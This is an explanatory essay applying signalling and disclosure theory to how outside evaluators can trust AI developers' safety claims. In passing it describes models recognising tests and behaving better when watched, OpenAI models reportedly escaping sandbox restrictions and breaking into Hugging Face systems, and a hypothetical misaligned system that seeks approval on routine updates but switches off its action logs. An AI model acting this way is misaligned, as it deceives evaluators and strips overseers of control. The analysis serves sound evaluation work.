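# Verifiable signals of AI system behaviour when evaluators and developers have different interests

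## What a signal must do when developer and evaluator want different things

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish claims that a model refuses to help with weapons, that it programs better than its rivals, or that its safeguards worked in an internal trial. Customers, insurers and governments act on such claims, though few can check them. The company holds most of the evidence and usually earns more when others believe the claim. An outsider who wants to know how the system behaves has to rely on what the company shows or does, and has to ask how each piece of evidence would have looked if the claim were false.

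Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants and firms, and much of their theory also applies to AI. One complication is that an AI system may behave differently during testing.

### The parties and their interests

The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI system and makes claims about it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An *evaluator* is anyone outside the developer's chain of command who judges those claims, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. An *auditor* is an evaluator who checks claims against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, identifies the people who rely on the evaluator's verdict as users, insurers, investors and policymakers. They want to know how the system will behave where they mean to use it, but they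 see the least of anyone, often only a published score or a redacted report.

The developer sees the most, because its staff know which versions they discarded, which tests went badly and what the system has done inside the company. But its staff do not know everything, and even a perfectly candid developer can pass on only what it has found out. Brundage and colleagues point to limits in developers' ability to anticipate the risks of what they build. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) trace such incidents to weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment.

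A developer's interests differ from an evaluator's over time, money and secrecy. It competes on speed and market position while also deciding whether its own product is too risky to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market flotations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is one side's claim in a court case, but any company in the same race has the incentive it describes.

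Secrecy is harder to judge, because developers have respectable reasons for it and can give the same reasons whether a model is safe or dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

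A developer sometimes wants its system to look dangerous. In the essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht observes that alarming results about what a model can do also advertise the model. A developer can encourage such results through the access it grants and what it features in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for bias just by assuming the truth is worse than the report.

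Evaluators have their own interests, including not displeasing developers. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of who gets to test AI models, cites earlier work finding that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

 

The developer often chooses the evaluator. When OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the right in many cases to approve each member of their teams and choose which staff they could interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

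Those pressures favour lenient verdicts, but others favour dramatic ones. Leicht writes that frightening findings do well in the press and on social media, and that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, and political or ideological ones as harder to identify and contain. An evaluator's reputation offers some protection against all these pressures, because people will trust its next verdict less if an earlier one proves wrong.

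The developer's and evaluator's interests also overlap. A developer gains when an evaluator finds a fault before it causes a costly incident, and a developer that has spent heavily on safety wants a verdict that buyers will believe. Without a credible signal, it cannot show that it differs from a competitor that has spent nothing.

The AI system's behaviour can also depend on whether it is being tested, even if the system doesn't want anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons that examining a finished model shortly before release is not enough.

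### Signals and types

A *signal* is anything observable from which an evaluator infers how a system behaves, such as a benchmark score or a developer's decision to delay a release. A system's *type* is the hidden fact that the signal should reveal, such as whether a programming agent leaves other people's computers alone when nobody is watching. Real systems are safe in some uses and unsafe in others, but sorting them into just two types, good and bad, keeps the arithmetic short.

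The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a signal. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose 99% of safe models pass a test. An evaluator can't tell from that figure alone whether passing is evidence of safety, because 99% of unsafe models might pass too, which would make the ratio 1.

*Cheap talk* is a message that takes no money or effort to send and that nobody can check, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously. A careless developer can publish the same statement, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want the same thing. For example, an evaluator can believe a developer who says a test server will be down on Tuesday, because the developer gains nothing by misleading them.

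In a *separating* outcome, different types send different signals. If only developers with safe models were willing to let a stranger choose the tests and publish the results, that willingness would identify them. In a *pooling* outcome, all types send the same signal, as when every developer announces that its model passed an internal safety review. Brundage and colleagues expect something close to pooling in an AI market without credible audits. Responsible developers would spend more on safety work, but less cautious ones would make similar claims for less money, so buyers would have no reason to pay more for the careful product. In the many cases between separating and pooling, some bad types imitate the good ones, and the likelihood ratio falls as more of them do so. Developers can escape pooling by sending a *costly signal*, which would leave a sender worse off if its claim were false,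 or by providing evidence that they can withhold but cannot forge.

### One attempt and ten

Take a test that a good system passes with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.10. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, has a simple form in odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

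An evaluator who starts at even odds moves to odds of 9.5 to 1 after a pass, which is a probability of 9.5 / 10.5, or about 90%.

A reported pass is weaker evidence if the developer builds ten variants of the system, tests each one in private and reports only the best result. If the system is bad, each variant fails with probability 0.9. All ten fail with probability 0.9^10 = 0.35, so the developer has at least one pass to report with probability 0.65. A good system is almost certain to produce a pass in ten attempts. The likelihood ratio therefore drops to 1 / 0.65, roughly 1.5, and a reported pass raises the probability that the system is good from 50% to only about 61%.

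The result also depends on the evaluator's prior belief. An evaluator who initially thought that only one system in ten was good would be 51% confident that a system was good after it passed on a single attempt, but only 15% confident if the pass was the best of ten attempts.

The developer in this example did not lie, since the variant it reported did pass the same test. But an evaluator who does not know about the nine results it withheld will put the probability that the system is good at 90%, when the right figure is 61%. Exactly one pass in ten attempts has a probability of about 0.39 if the system is bad and about two in a hundred billion if it is good, so the full results behind a favourable report could be close to proof that the system is bad.

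The calculation assumes that the variants pass or fail independently. Ten versions of one model share most of their training and probably many of their faults. If they all passed or failed together, the extra attempts would not help the developer, and the figure for a bad system would stay at 0.10. Real cases presumably lie between 0.10 and 0.65, and an outsider will seldom know where.

An evaluator can sometimes fix this problem by rerunning the test on the reported variant. If the earlier pass was luck, a bad system will pass the rerun only one time in ten, so a second pass is strong evidence that the system is good. If the variant passed because it suits this particular test, it will pass every time, and the rerun adds no evidence.

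### Three questions for any signal

In the example, the signal's strength depends on one number, the chance that a bad system still ends up with a reported pass. The higher this chance, the weaker the signal. It can rise in three ways, and each suggests a question.

A signal must help the evaluator judge whether the developer's report is true, whether the result was selected, and whether tested behaviour predicts behaviour in use. A developer might announce a pass that never happened, or test one model and sell another. It might also report a real pass that was the best of many results. Even a true and complete report can mislead if real users ask different things from the testers, if the developer later changes the model, or if the model detects that it is being tested.

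The table puts illustrative numbers on each, starting from even odds and using the same test.

| What happens | Reported pass if good | Reported pass if bad | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the system is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, reported truthfully | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 90% |
| Developer reports half of all failures as passes | 0.975 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Developer reports the best of ten attempts | about 1 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 61% |
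| A bad system recognises the test half the time and then passes as often as a good one | 0.95 | 0.525 | 1.8 | 64% |

Large-scale fraud does about as much harm here as quietly choosing which results to report, or as a model that recognises half its tests. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Even a perfect guarantee that the reported score is genuine would not reveal the nine missing results.

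Brundage and colleagues find much the same gaps in what developers now publish. Public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether its results generalise, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. They add that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

How far an evaluator can pursue the three questions depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, for example by requesting malware and counting refusals. *White-box* access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activations (the values it computes while answering), so an evaluator could look for signs that the model has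 recognised a test. *Outside-the-box* access covers training methods, code, documentation and the results of internal evaluations.

Opinion on black-box testing has shifted. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that the results of such testing are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That holds if the system responds to a test exactly as it responds to a customer, but evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, puts this in doubt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solidified academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny. Practice has changed more slowly. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that most outside evaluations still tested models through an external interface. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly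 the same access as its own risk assessors, though Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as off limits.

Deeper access helps with some questions more than others. Weights and activations may show an evaluator whether a model's good behaviour is likely to last outside the test, but they don't show the nine variants that the developer discarded. To learn about those, the evaluator needs the training and testing records and some reason to think they are complete.

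## When cost makes a signal honest

An evaluator who cannot check a developer's testing records can still look for signals that would be too costly for a developer with an unsafe system to send. "Job Market Signaling" (Spence, 1973) showed when such signals are informative, and biologists have since debated for decades which costs keep signals honest.

### The job market model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. The employer can see the applicant's education, which takes money, time and effort to acquire. Spence asked when education would be informative, even if it did not make anyone better at the job.

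In his example, low-productivity workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a low-productivity worker *y* and a high-productivity worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least *y\** of education is highly productive and that everyone else is not, and pays them accordingly. Nobody will buy more than *y\**, because the extra brings no extra pay, and nobody will buy a smaller amount for the same reason. Each applicant therefore compares two options:

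- A low-productivity worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, and so stays out if *y\** is above 1.
- A high-productivity worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and so buys it if *y\** is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly. The employer later sees how productive the new staff are, finds that its belief was right, and keeps the requirement. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming.

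The sorting can be wasteful. A requirement of 1.9 identifies the same people as a requirement of 1.1 but costs them more. If half the workers are of each type, signalling leaves every worker worse off. Employers who couldn't see education would pay everyone the average, 1.5, whereas with signalling, low-productivity workers get 1 and high-productivity workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

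Spence limited his argument to markets with many senders who each appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers are few and release models repeatedly, so the fear of losing such a reputation can discourage false signals, in addition to the signal's cost.

### Days of inspection

Suppose being trusted is worth 100 to any developer, and buyers trust a developer only after an outside inspection of a certain length. Each day of inspection costs a safe developer 2, mostly in staff time. It costs an unsafe developer 8, because its staff must also repair or hide whatever the inspectors might find. The unsafe developer will refuse any inspection longer than 12.5 days, since 8 × 12.5 = 100. The safe developer will accept up to 50 days, since 2 × 50 = 100. If buyers require an inspection of between 12.5 and 50 days, only the safe developer will accept it.

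Buyers in this example learn everything from the developer's willingness to be inspected, so they would learn just as much if the inspectors never wrote a report.

A 13-day inspection costs the safe developer 26 and leaves it 74 better off, while a 49-day one leaves it only 2 better off and gives buyers no further information. A real evaluator would have to guess the unsafe developer's costs, though, and might want a margin for error. If an unsafe developer's cost were 5 a day, it would pay 65 for a 13-day inspection and still profit. A 25-day inspection would deter any unsafe developer whose cost was above 4 a day, but would cost a safe one 50.

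The method fails if inspection costs both developers the same. If each day costs them 5, both accept any inspection of up to 20 days and refuse a longer one, so an evaluator can't use the length of inspection to tell them apart. Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for the better type.

It also fails if the unsafe developer has much more to gain. Suppose that trust is worth 500 to it, perhaps because it could not otherwise sell its product at all, while a safe developer could win buyers slowly through its record. Deterring the unsafe developer now takes 62.5 days, and the safe one will bear only 50. In general, some length of inspection will work only if

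unsafe developer's gain / unsafe developer's daily cost < safe developer's gain / safe developer's daily cost

The unsafe developer's daily cost here is four times the safe developer's, so the method fails once the unsafe developer's gain exceeds 400, which is four times the safe developer's gain.

Even with the right costs and gains, a signal fails if it is available only in the wrong sizes. Spence's example is education that applicants can buy only in lumps of one or three units. Similarly, if the only inspections on offer lasted a week or three months, both developers would accept the week and refuse the three months.

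Buyers' existing beliefs can also stop developers from using a workable signal. Suppose buyers think nine in ten developers are safe, and their trust is already worth 90 to an uninspected developer. Inspection could then add only 10, so a safe developer would accept at most five days of it. If buyers insist on 13 days, no developer volunteers, and buyers never see evidence that might change their minds.

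Buyers can also learn nothing from an inspection because every developer accepts it. Suppose that half of all developers are safe, and that buyers regard a five-day inspection as normal and a refusal as proof of danger. Accepting is worth 50, because buyers still cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones. It costs an unsafe developer 40, so every developer accepts. In Spence's model, a job requirement can likewise persist although employers learn nothing from it. The same could be true of a routine test that every AI developer takes before a release.

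All these calculations assume that the developer knows whether its system is safe. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe also expects to pay 2 a day, so it will volunteer as readily as one that is right. Volunteering is therefore evidence of what the developer believes, and it is weaker evidence of safety when the developer's own testing is poor.

### Handicaps and the price of cheating

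Biologists faced a similar puzzle with the peacock's train, which looks like a burden but which peahens seem to treat as a sign of quality. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed what became known as the *handicap principle*, which holds that such signals are reliable because they are costly. On his account, a peacock that can survive with such a burden must be in good condition.

Alan Grafen modelled Zahavi's handicap principle mathematically in 1990. In his model, a given display reduces a male's chances of survival more if he is in poor condition, so each male's best level of display matches his quality. Grafen took this as confirmation of the principle, and many textbooks repeated his conclusion.

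Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. Displays in the model are honest because a poor-quality male would lose more by exaggerating than he would gain, whatever an honest display costs a high-quality male. They cite several models, including that of Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), to show that honest signals need not cost honest senders anything.

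The inspection example works the same way. If the safe developer's cost falls from 2 a day to nothing, the unsafe developer still refuses anything over 12.5 days, and only the upper limit of 50 days disappears. If the cost rises to 10 a day for both developers, the signal becomes more expensive but buyers learn nothing from it.

A signal can also be honest because high-quality senders gain more from it than low-quality ones, as in models by the biologist Charles Godfray that Számadó and colleagues cite. The same could hold for AI developers if an unsafe system would soon cause an incident and destroy the trust its developer had won. Suppose that inspection costs both developers 5 a day, but that trust is worth 100 to the safe one and only 40 to the unsafe one. The unsafe developer would accept up to 8 days of inspection and the safe one up to 20, so only the safe one would accept a 10-day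 inspection.

Számadó and colleagues build on this in their signalling trade-off theory, which holds that when interests conflict, differences in how senders' costs and benefits trade off are both necessary and sufficient for honest signals. Two of the three authors have campaigned against the handicap principle for years, but an evaluator of AI doesn't need to accept their claim that biologists should reject it outright. The narrower point already follows from Spence's two conditions, because the low-productivity worker's costs alone set the minimum requirement of 1.

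A developer's large safety budget is evidence of care only to the extent that a careless competitor would have found the same spending less worthwhile. The size of the budget is not enough by itself, because a careless competitor with the same money could have spent as much.

### A fine that honest developers do not pay

A penalty for false claims can deter cheating at almost no cost to anyone else. Suppose that evaluators catch a false safety claim with probability 0.2, and that a developer they catch loses its gain of 100 and pays a fine *F*. The expected return from lying is

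0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × *F*

The expected gain from lying falls to zero at a fine of 400, and any larger fine makes lying a loss on average. An honest developer keeps its 100 and pays nothing. Its claim can be a single sentence on a website, because the evaluator is relying on the fine a liar would expect to pay.

The fine has to exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *G* is the gain from lying and *p* is the probability of detection. The required fine rises steeply as detection becomes less likely. With a gain of 100, it is just over 100 if evaluators catch half of all false claims, but more than 1,900 if they catch only one in twenty. The formula treats *p* as given, although in practice *p* depends on what evidence the developer has to hand over. A larger gain is easier to deal with here than in the inspection example. If lying would bring an unsafe developer 500 and evaluators catch one false claim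 in five, the fine has to exceed 2,000, but an honest developer still pays nothing.

Fines have limits. A developer that would go bankrupt at 1,000 has no more to fear from a fine of 2,000. Honest developers can also be fined by mistake. If evaluators wrongly convict an honest developer 2% of the time, a fine of 400 costs it 10 on average, including the cost of lost trust. A developer that sincerely believed a false claim would also pay the same fine as a liar, unless the rules distinguish between them. That might encourage developers to test more carefully, or to say as little as possible.

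### Four ways to attach a cost

Scholars of international relations sort costly signals into four categories, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these categories to AI and is the source of the examples in the table. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same categories to ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival.

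| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, sometimes in a stream | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
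| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the outlay | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

*Tying hands* works like the fine, but the penalty is usually lost reputation. An honest sender loses nothing, but the penalty has to be larger than a dishonest sender's gain. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could restrain a state on the verge of overwhelming power, since other countries might soon be unable to punish it and its own voters might not want to.

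*Sunk costs* are weaker evidence than they look. Patell and Guest explain that an aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from lulling its rivals, so it would pay any sum that the restrained state would. Similarly, the unsafe developer with 500 to gain will match a safe developer's spending on a testing facility up to 100, beyond which the safe developer will stop spending. The facility might still improve the company's products, but that benefit is separate from the signal.

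*Installment costs* have the same weakness if the sender incurs them however it behaves. CSET also gives the example of accounting tools that track how data centres use AI chips. An unsafe developer could afford to run such a tool as easily as a safe one. But it might not be able to risk a record of its chip use, which could expose a training run it had denied. The tool is useful mainly because it raises the chance of detection.

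Patell and Guest consider *reducible costs* more promising, and suggest that a state could place assets in escrow, which it would recover if it kept its promise and forfeit if it did not. An AI developer could similarly deposit 400 with a third party before a release and get it back after two years if nobody had shown its safety claims to be false. The deposit would deter false claims as strongly as the 400 fine, and the developer could not escape the loss by going bankrupt. An honest developer would lose only what the money could have earned elsewhere, about 40 over two years at 5% a year. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such arrangements have little precedent and that the deposit might have to be enormous to outweigh the gain from cheating.

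They also describe two problems that apply to companies as much as to states. First, the sender may become more powerful, so that a penalty that looks severe today becomes trivial once the sender is much richer. Second, the sender's type may change. A careful developer can acquire new managers or a faster competitor, and a signal that accurately reflected its intentions one year may be out of date the next.

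A sender could avoid having to set the right price by making the harmful act impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee and give the example of an AI system that would refuse to help attack another country, whoever asked. But they note that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training behind such refusals. The developer holds the weights, so an outsider would also need to know that the developer had not altered the model since the demonstration.

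### A dropped pledge and a shelved model

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The original wording was softer than this summary. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind.

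This was an attempt at tying hands, and it had the right structure, because a promise to pause costs more to a developer that expects its safeguards to fall behind than to one that expects them to keep up. But Anthropic wrote the policy, judged whether its models had crossed the thresholds and could amend the text. The penalty for backing out was whatever customers, staff and journalists chose to impose. A careless developer could have made the same pledge in 2023, enjoyed the goodwill, and withdrawn the pledge when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot serve as signals on their own, because they have to match the sender's conduct reliably.

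Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic (2026) added that the capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected, so tests could not show whether a model was dangerous or safe. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards future models would need.

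Dropping the pledge would probably not have been more costly for an unsafe developer than for a safe one. A careless company would want the freedom to keep developing, and a careful one might want it too, if it thought that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Rosenstock anticipates this difficulty, noting that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. Either company would have faced some criticism for the change. An unsafe one might even have preferred to keep the pledge and interpret its ambiguous thresholds in its own favour. Anthropic says it considered defining the higher safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

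The removal is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic's models are safe. It is stronger evidence about pledges, because a leading developer withdrew a central commitment before that commitment had forced it to stop. Anthropic's policy version history lists three more revisions by 26 May 2026. An evaluator who sees a similar promise from any developer should ask who can amend it and what the developer would lose by doing so.

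Some parts of the replacement are more promising as signals than others. Version 3.0 introduced a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding and will grade in public. A careless developer could easily publish such goals. The new policy also requires a report on risks every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, review by outside experts who see the report with few or no redactions. Such review resembles the inspection example, because an unsafe developer has more to fear from informed readers. But Anthropic appoints the reviewers, and its models did not yet require external review when it published the policy. An unsafe developer would find it harder to accept embedded evaluators, who can look beyond the report.

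Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. Withholding a finished product costs a company more in the short term than announcing a principle, but an evaluator still has to compare what withholding it would have cost a careful company with what it would have cost a careless one.

Suppose releasing a model would bring in 100 but probably cause harm worth 150, of which only 30 would fall on the developer. A careful developer counts all the harm, so it is better off by 50 if it shelves the model. A careless one counts only its own share, so it would give up 70. Shelving the model therefore shows which kind of developer it is. However, both kinds would shelve the model if it would have earned only 20, or if the developer's own share of the harm rose to 110. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging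 Face's systems that summer, and even a careless company might have expected another incident to be very expensive.

Outsiders do not know what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned or what OpenAI feared from releasing it. The decision to shelve the model is some evidence that the company will act on a bad test result, and probably better evidence than a promise to do so. It is much less informative about the models OpenAI continued to sell, since shelving one model does not increase what OpenAI would lose by overlooking a fault in another.

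### When the AI system is the sender

In all these cases, an organisation sends the signal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, ask whether an AI system's own choices could work as a costly signal. They present the idea as speculative and apply it to advanced systems that might act strategically to protect their goals, for example by resisting changes to those goals or evading shutdown.

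Their proposal starts from what such a system loses when a person overrules it. A system whose goals match the person's loses little, because the person will usually choose what it would have chosen anyway, but one with different goals loses more. A system's willingness to ask for human input might therefore signal its *alignment*, meaning how closely its goals match what people want. Asking would play the part of education in Spence's model, and the misaligned system would be the applicant who finds education harder.

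Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a misaligned system could ask for approval often, but only for decisions on which it agreed with people or had little to lose, and act alone on the rest. Suppose a system managing a company's computers asks before nine routine updates but not before switching off the logs that record its actions. It has sought approval for 90% of its decisions but avoided oversight on the one that mattered. They suggest that a more complex design, which considered the substance of requests as well as their number, might still work.

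One such design would let the evaluator choose which decisions needed approval, so that the system could not ask only when it had little to lose. But the evaluator would then need to know in advance where the system's goals were likely to differ from people's, which is much of what the signal was supposed to reveal.

A developer can reward a model for asking permission until it does so by habit, whatever its other tendencies. Frequent requests would then be evidence of how the developer trained the model, and an evaluator could not assume that they would be more costly for a misaligned model.

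## When checkable evidence is disclosed and when it is withheld

An evaluator would have less need for costly signals if it could see all of a developer's test results. A developer can often supply results it could not have forged, for example by letting the evaluator rerun a test. But the developer also chooses which results to supply, and the evaluator has to decide what to infer from the ones it doesn't see. Economic models of this choice show when a developer will volunteer even its bad results and when it will withhold them.

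### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled cheap talk between a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it, where their interests overlap but are not the same. In their model, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the receiver learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose a system's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The evaluator wants an accurate estimate, and the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, perhaps because a larger exaggeration would attract customers who would soon complain. The developer cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the evaluator believed exact figures, a developer whose system had a reliability of 0.5 would report 0.6. The evaluator would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then add more.

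Two vague messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can still work. The evaluator takes the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. A developer below 0.3 prefers the low estimate because the high one is further from the estimate it wants.

In this example, the dividing line is 0.5 minus twice the exaggeration the developer wants. If the developer wants 0.2, the line falls to 0.1, and it sends the same message, "above 0.1", for nine systems in ten. If it wants 0.25 or more, no message is informative. If it wants only 0.05, three different messages can be informative, with dividing lines at about 0.13 and 0.47.

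A developer that always wants the evaluator's estimate to be as high as possible can't communicate anything through claims the evaluator can't check, because every developer would make whichever claim raised the estimate most. Most public claims about AI safety are probably close to this case.

Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides expect to do best with the most detailed messages their interests allow, if they compare the outcomes before the sender learns the truth. A developer can therefore lose from its own incentive to exaggerate, and may want evidence that others can check. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem itself stands.)

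### How silence unravels

*Verifiable disclosure* is evidence that the sender can withhold but cannot forge. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a seller with such evidence may end up disclosing all of it, however bad.

In a hypothetical example, five developers have all run the same test and scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer got which.

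1. If nobody publishes, buyers value every system at the average, 50. The developer with 100 does better by publishing.
2. The other four average 37.5, so the developer with 75 publishes.
3. The remaining three average 25, so the developer with 50 publishes.
4. The last two average 12.5, so the developer with 25 publishes.
5. Only the developer with 0 is left, and buyers know its score without seeing it.

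Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman showed that it does not depend on competition. In his example, a single seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and may describe the contents vaguely but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Similarly, if a developer announces that its model refuses "more than 90%" of dangerous requests, the true figure is probably not much higher than 90%.

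Grossman assumed that buyers could check any statement after the sale at no cost. He also assumed that the seller would never deal with them again, which gave the seller the strongest reason to hide bad news. Under these conditions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

Many claims about AI are too vague or too expensive to check. For products whose quality is hard to check, Grossman considered a warranty against a failure that everyone can observe. Buyers would suspect that a seller offering less than full cover had poor goods, so even sellers of poor goods would offer full cover. For example, an AI developer could promise to pay for any files that its programming agent wrongly deletes. But Grossman's result requires that the chance of failure depend only on the product's quality. An agent's failures also depend on what customers ask it to do, so a developer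 with a good system might have an innocent reason to limit the warranty.

Milgrom pointed out that the argument requires buyers to be able to check both the evidence and the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme form of verification. He also examined a seller with many results and a buyer who has time for only a few. The seller reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one. The buyer avoids being fooled only because they know how many results there are. Likewise, an evaluator who knew that a developer had tested ten variants could correctly discount the best one's result.

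Unravelling also stops early if disclosure has drawbacks for the developer. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, buyers pay what they think a system is worth, and everyone knows the developer has a result. Publishing costs the developer 0.1, perhaps because the report would help competitors. A developer with quality *t* gets *t* − 0.1 if it publishes. If it stays silent along with everyone below it, it gets their average, *t*/2. The two are equal at *t* = 0.2, so developers below 0.2 stay silent. Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are misuse and commercial sensitivity. Both are drawbacks of this kind, and a developer could avoid much of them by showing the results to an evaluator in confidence.

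### When the evidence may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. Later theorists took from his work the explanation that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information to disclose.

Suppose a system's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer has conclusive evidence of it with probability *p*. A developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Let *t* be buyers' estimate of the system's quality when the developer publishes nothing. A developer with evidence publishes it if the system's quality is above *t* and otherwise stays silent.

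Two groups of developers stay silent:

- A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2.
- A share *pt* have evidence of a quality below *t*, and their average is *t*/2.

Buyers' estimate has to equal the average over both groups:

*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

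*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that evidence exists | Developers withhold anything below | Share of developers who stay silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even slight doubt about whether a developer has evidence lets developers withhold many bad results. When 99 in 100 developers have evidence, they can still safely withhold the worst 9% of it. When only half have evidence, evaluators will estimate the quality of a developer that withholds its evidence at 0.41, even if its true quality is 0.05.

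This leads buyers to undervalue developers who really have no evidence. Their average quality is 0.5, but buyers value them at 0.41 if half of all developers have evidence, and at 0.24 if nine in ten do.

Tests with ambiguous results have the same effect as missing tests. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a test that is occasionally inconclusive. A seller announces a good result but withholds a bad one, so buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. An AI developer might similarly excuse a bad result by saying that the test environment crashed, or that the score was meaningless because the model had recognised the test. These excuses are plausible because both problems do occur.

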